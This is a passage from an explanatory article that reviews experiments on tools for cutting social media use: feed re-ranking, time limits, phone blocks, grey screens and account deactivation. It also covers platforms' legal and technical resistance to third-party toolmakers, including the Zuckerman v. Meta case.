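The effect on time is less clear. The 2024 draft reported no statistically significant change. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the version *Science* published in November 2025 found that people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw fewer posts, though they reacted to a slightly larger share of them. In an earlier experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán, McCrosky and Stalinski (2022), people also spent less time on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube when an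 extension hid toxic posts there for six weeks. But in the six-month trial by Stray and colleagues, time rose slightly on some platforms and fell slightly on others.

That longer trial found no effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially when the extension added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey.

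The designers of these rankings wanted to reduce hostility, so their results don't show what a ranking built to prevent unwanted viewing could do. Tournesol, a research project, is a little closer to such a ranking. Its users compare pairs of YouTube videos, and its extension uses their judgements to recommend videos on YouTube. Zuckerman and Brickman suggest that people who use it might make shorter visits, but they cite no test of this.

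### What a re-ranking tool needs

An extension can reorder Ruth's feed without the platform's cooperation if she lets it read and change the platform's pages and the posts arrive in a form it can recognise. But it normally gets only the posts that the platform has already chosen, as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*. If X sends 35 posts and 30 are arguments, the extension can put the other five first, but it can't promote a gardening post that X didn't send, and Ruth will still reach the arguments if she keeps scrolling.

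An extension can add posts from elsewhere, such as a list of chosen accounts, but collecting them may require expensive access to the platform's data. Scoring posts also takes time, and in the experiment on X the feed took about three seconds longer to load at first. Ruth would also have to trust whoever runs the server, because the software that reorders her feed can also read it.

Phones are a bigger obstacle because an extension can't change what the X app shows. Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues therefore built a separate app, Twilly, that showed participants an altered version of their X timelines (*Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*). About half the participants dropped out, more than the researchers had expected. Participants could also keep using the ordinary X app, where the researchers neither changed nor recorded anything.

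### Limits, locks and grey screens

A time limit caps total time spent without changing the feed. Limits that people set for themselves reduced use in the *Digital Addiction* experiment. Lockout apps make the limit hard to get past. In 2019, Jaejeung Kim and colleagues tested one called GoalKeeper with 36 people for four weeks. Locking people out reduced use more than warning them did, but it also caused more frustration, partly because people sometimes needed their phones for something they hadn't foreseen.

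In a trial published in 2025, Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 people to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use computers. Phone use roughly halved, and people reported better mental health and wellbeing and did better on a test of sustained attention. Yet only about a quarter kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. The app also cut off maps and train times, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from losing feeds.

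Ruth could instead turn her screen grey, which makes every app duller without blocking anything. Alex Holte and Richard Ferraro reported in 2020 that students who did this for eight to ten days used their phones for about 38 fewer minutes a day. The setting is free and takes seconds to turn on, but Ruth could turn it off just as quickly, and an effect measured over ten days may not last for a year.

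### Leaving for a month

Deactivating an account removes the feed, the notifications and everything else. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. *A Controlled Study of Interventions for Self-Control on Facebook* reports that 580 people left and 1,081 stayed.

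Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People watched more television and spent more time with family and friends, but they knew less about the news. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, so someone who had left would feel better than someone who had stayed about 53 times in 100. Several weeks after the experiment, people who had left were using the Facebook app about 22% less than those who had stayed, so most had gone back.

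Allcott and another team found even smaller benefits in a much larger study during the 2020 election, published in 2025. People who left Facebook for six weeks had an emotional state 0.06 standard deviations better than people who left for only one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04. Some people could have benefited a lot despite the small average, but Ruth has little reason to expect that leaving will transform her mood.

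### The tools side by side

The researchers tested these tools on different people and measured use in different ways, so the figures in this table don't rank them.

| Tool | What it blocks | Measured effect | Effort | Works in phone apps? | How a platform can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced pause | Opening an app on impulse | 57% fewer openings, with no comparison group | Tricky set-up, then a few seconds each time | Yes | Send more notifications |
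| Feed-hiding extension | Recommendations | Shorter visits | Quick to install | No | Change the page's code |
| Mass unfollowing | Posts from followed accounts | 40% to 64% less time on Facebook in 2021 | Up to an hour for 1,000 contacts | Yes | Show strangers' posts, or threaten the toolmaker |
| Re-ranking extension | Nothing, but moves some posts down | Usually little change in time | Low, but the tool reads the feed | No | Change the code, or restrict data |
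| Self-set time limit | Use beyond a chosen time | 22 fewer minutes a day | Choosing and keeping a limit | Yes | Move people to its website |
| Phone internet block | Everything online on the phone | Phone use roughly halved | High; about a quarter kept it on | Yes | Little it can do |
| Grey screen | Colour | 38 fewer minutes a day on the phone | One setting | Yes | Little it can do |
| Deactivation | The whole service | About an hour a day freed | Easy to start, hard to keep up | Yes | Make it easy to come back |
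| Ad blocker | Advertisements | Up to about 6% more time on Facebook | Low | Mostly no | Build advertisements into videos |

Apple and Google have more power over phone tools than the video platforms do, because they control what one app can do to another. The app one sec, for example, makes users pause before they open a distracting app. To set it up on an iPhone, a reviewer for Bustle had to connect it to Apple's Shortcuts app, which she found tricky. If Apple removed that connection, the pause would stop working.

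### Who keeps using them

Many people who try these tools already want to cut down, or at least don't mind doing so. In the unfollowing trial, the researchers told people before they enrolled that they might lose their whole feed, which probably put off anyone who loved it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, points out that the re-ranking experiment included only people who used X in a browser and were willing to change their experience of it. This matters less if Ruth wants to cut down too, but the results are a poor guide to what would happen if a parent put these tools on a reluctant teenager's phone.

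People also override their own rules. Even with one sec, they continued to the target app almost two-thirds of the time. A tool that is easy to override does little when self-control is low, but people may uninstall a stricter one.

average reduction = share who keep the tool × reduction among those who keep it

The tool with the biggest effect in a short trial may not be the best one to install, because fewer people may keep using it. None of these trials followed people for a year, so the shares in this example are invented. Suppose 30% of people would keep the strict version of the unfollowing tool for a year and 80% would keep the version that lets them follow friends again. If the effects lasted, the strict version would cut average use by about 19% (0.3 × 64%) and the milder one by 32% (0.8 × 40%).

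### Where the time goes

Ruth may also move to another app. If she spends 30 minutes less on one video app and 20 minutes more on another, she has saved only 10 minutes, but a study that tracked only the first app would report 30. The one sec study and the unfollowing trial both have this weakness.

Two experiments found different effects on the use of other apps. Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2022) asked half of a group of students to use social media for no more than ten minutes a day. Those students switched to instant messaging, and their total time on devices didn't fall. Their wellbeing and grades didn't clearly change either. In the other experiment, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 also used other social media less.

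Age may explain part of the difference, since students have many ways to reach the same friends. The result also depends on why Ruth was using the app. If she was bored, another feed will relieve the boredom just as well, so she would be wise to restrict all her feeds at once. If she moves from a feed to messages from friends, her unwanted screen time may fall even if the total stays the same.

### Toolmakers depend on the platforms

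Platforms can also stop people from offering these tools. Block Party let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or shared an abusive post. It dropped this feature after Elon Musk bought Twitter and sharply raised the price of the official connection for outside software, which Block Party relied on. Grayjay is an app that gathers videos from several services into one feed and removes YouTube's advertisements. YouTube's lawyers have sent its makers two letters demanding that they stop.

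Platforms have some good reasons to be wary. Facebook restricted outside access after a personality quiz collected data on 87 million users, which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used to target advertisements. Grayjay also costs video makers their share of advertising revenue. Zuckerman and Brickman generally favour middleware, but they think regulators should be sceptical of Grayjay for that reason.

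Facebook's treatment of Barclay is harder to justify. His extension, Unfollow Everything, only automated something that Facebook already let people do by hand. Facebook sent him a cease-and-desist letter and banned him from the site for life. He withdrew the tool in 2021 because he feared a lawsuit, according to Fortune (2024).

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a new version and use it to study how an empty feed affects people. On 1 May 2024, before he had released it, the Knight First Amendment Institute sued Meta on his behalf. According to the Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he asked the court to declare that Section 230 protected him from liability. This American law is best known for shielding platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, but it also protects people who provide tools for filtering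 out unwanted material. Failing that, he asked the court to declare that the tool broke neither Meta's terms nor the laws against unauthorised computer access.

On 22 November 2024, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the case without prejudice, so Zuckerman can sue again. According to the Knight Institute, which now lists the case as concluded, she thought he needed to write the tool before the court could rule on it. The court therefore never decided whether Section 230 protects a tool like this.

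In December 2025, Zuckerman and Brickman wrote that Meta had taken many steps that made it hard to write working code. They want the law to protect tools that filter or re-rank a user's own feed, and to require large platforms to give outside software access at prices close to cost. Without that requirement, even a win in court might not help Ruth much, because Meta could still change its code every time the tool began to work.
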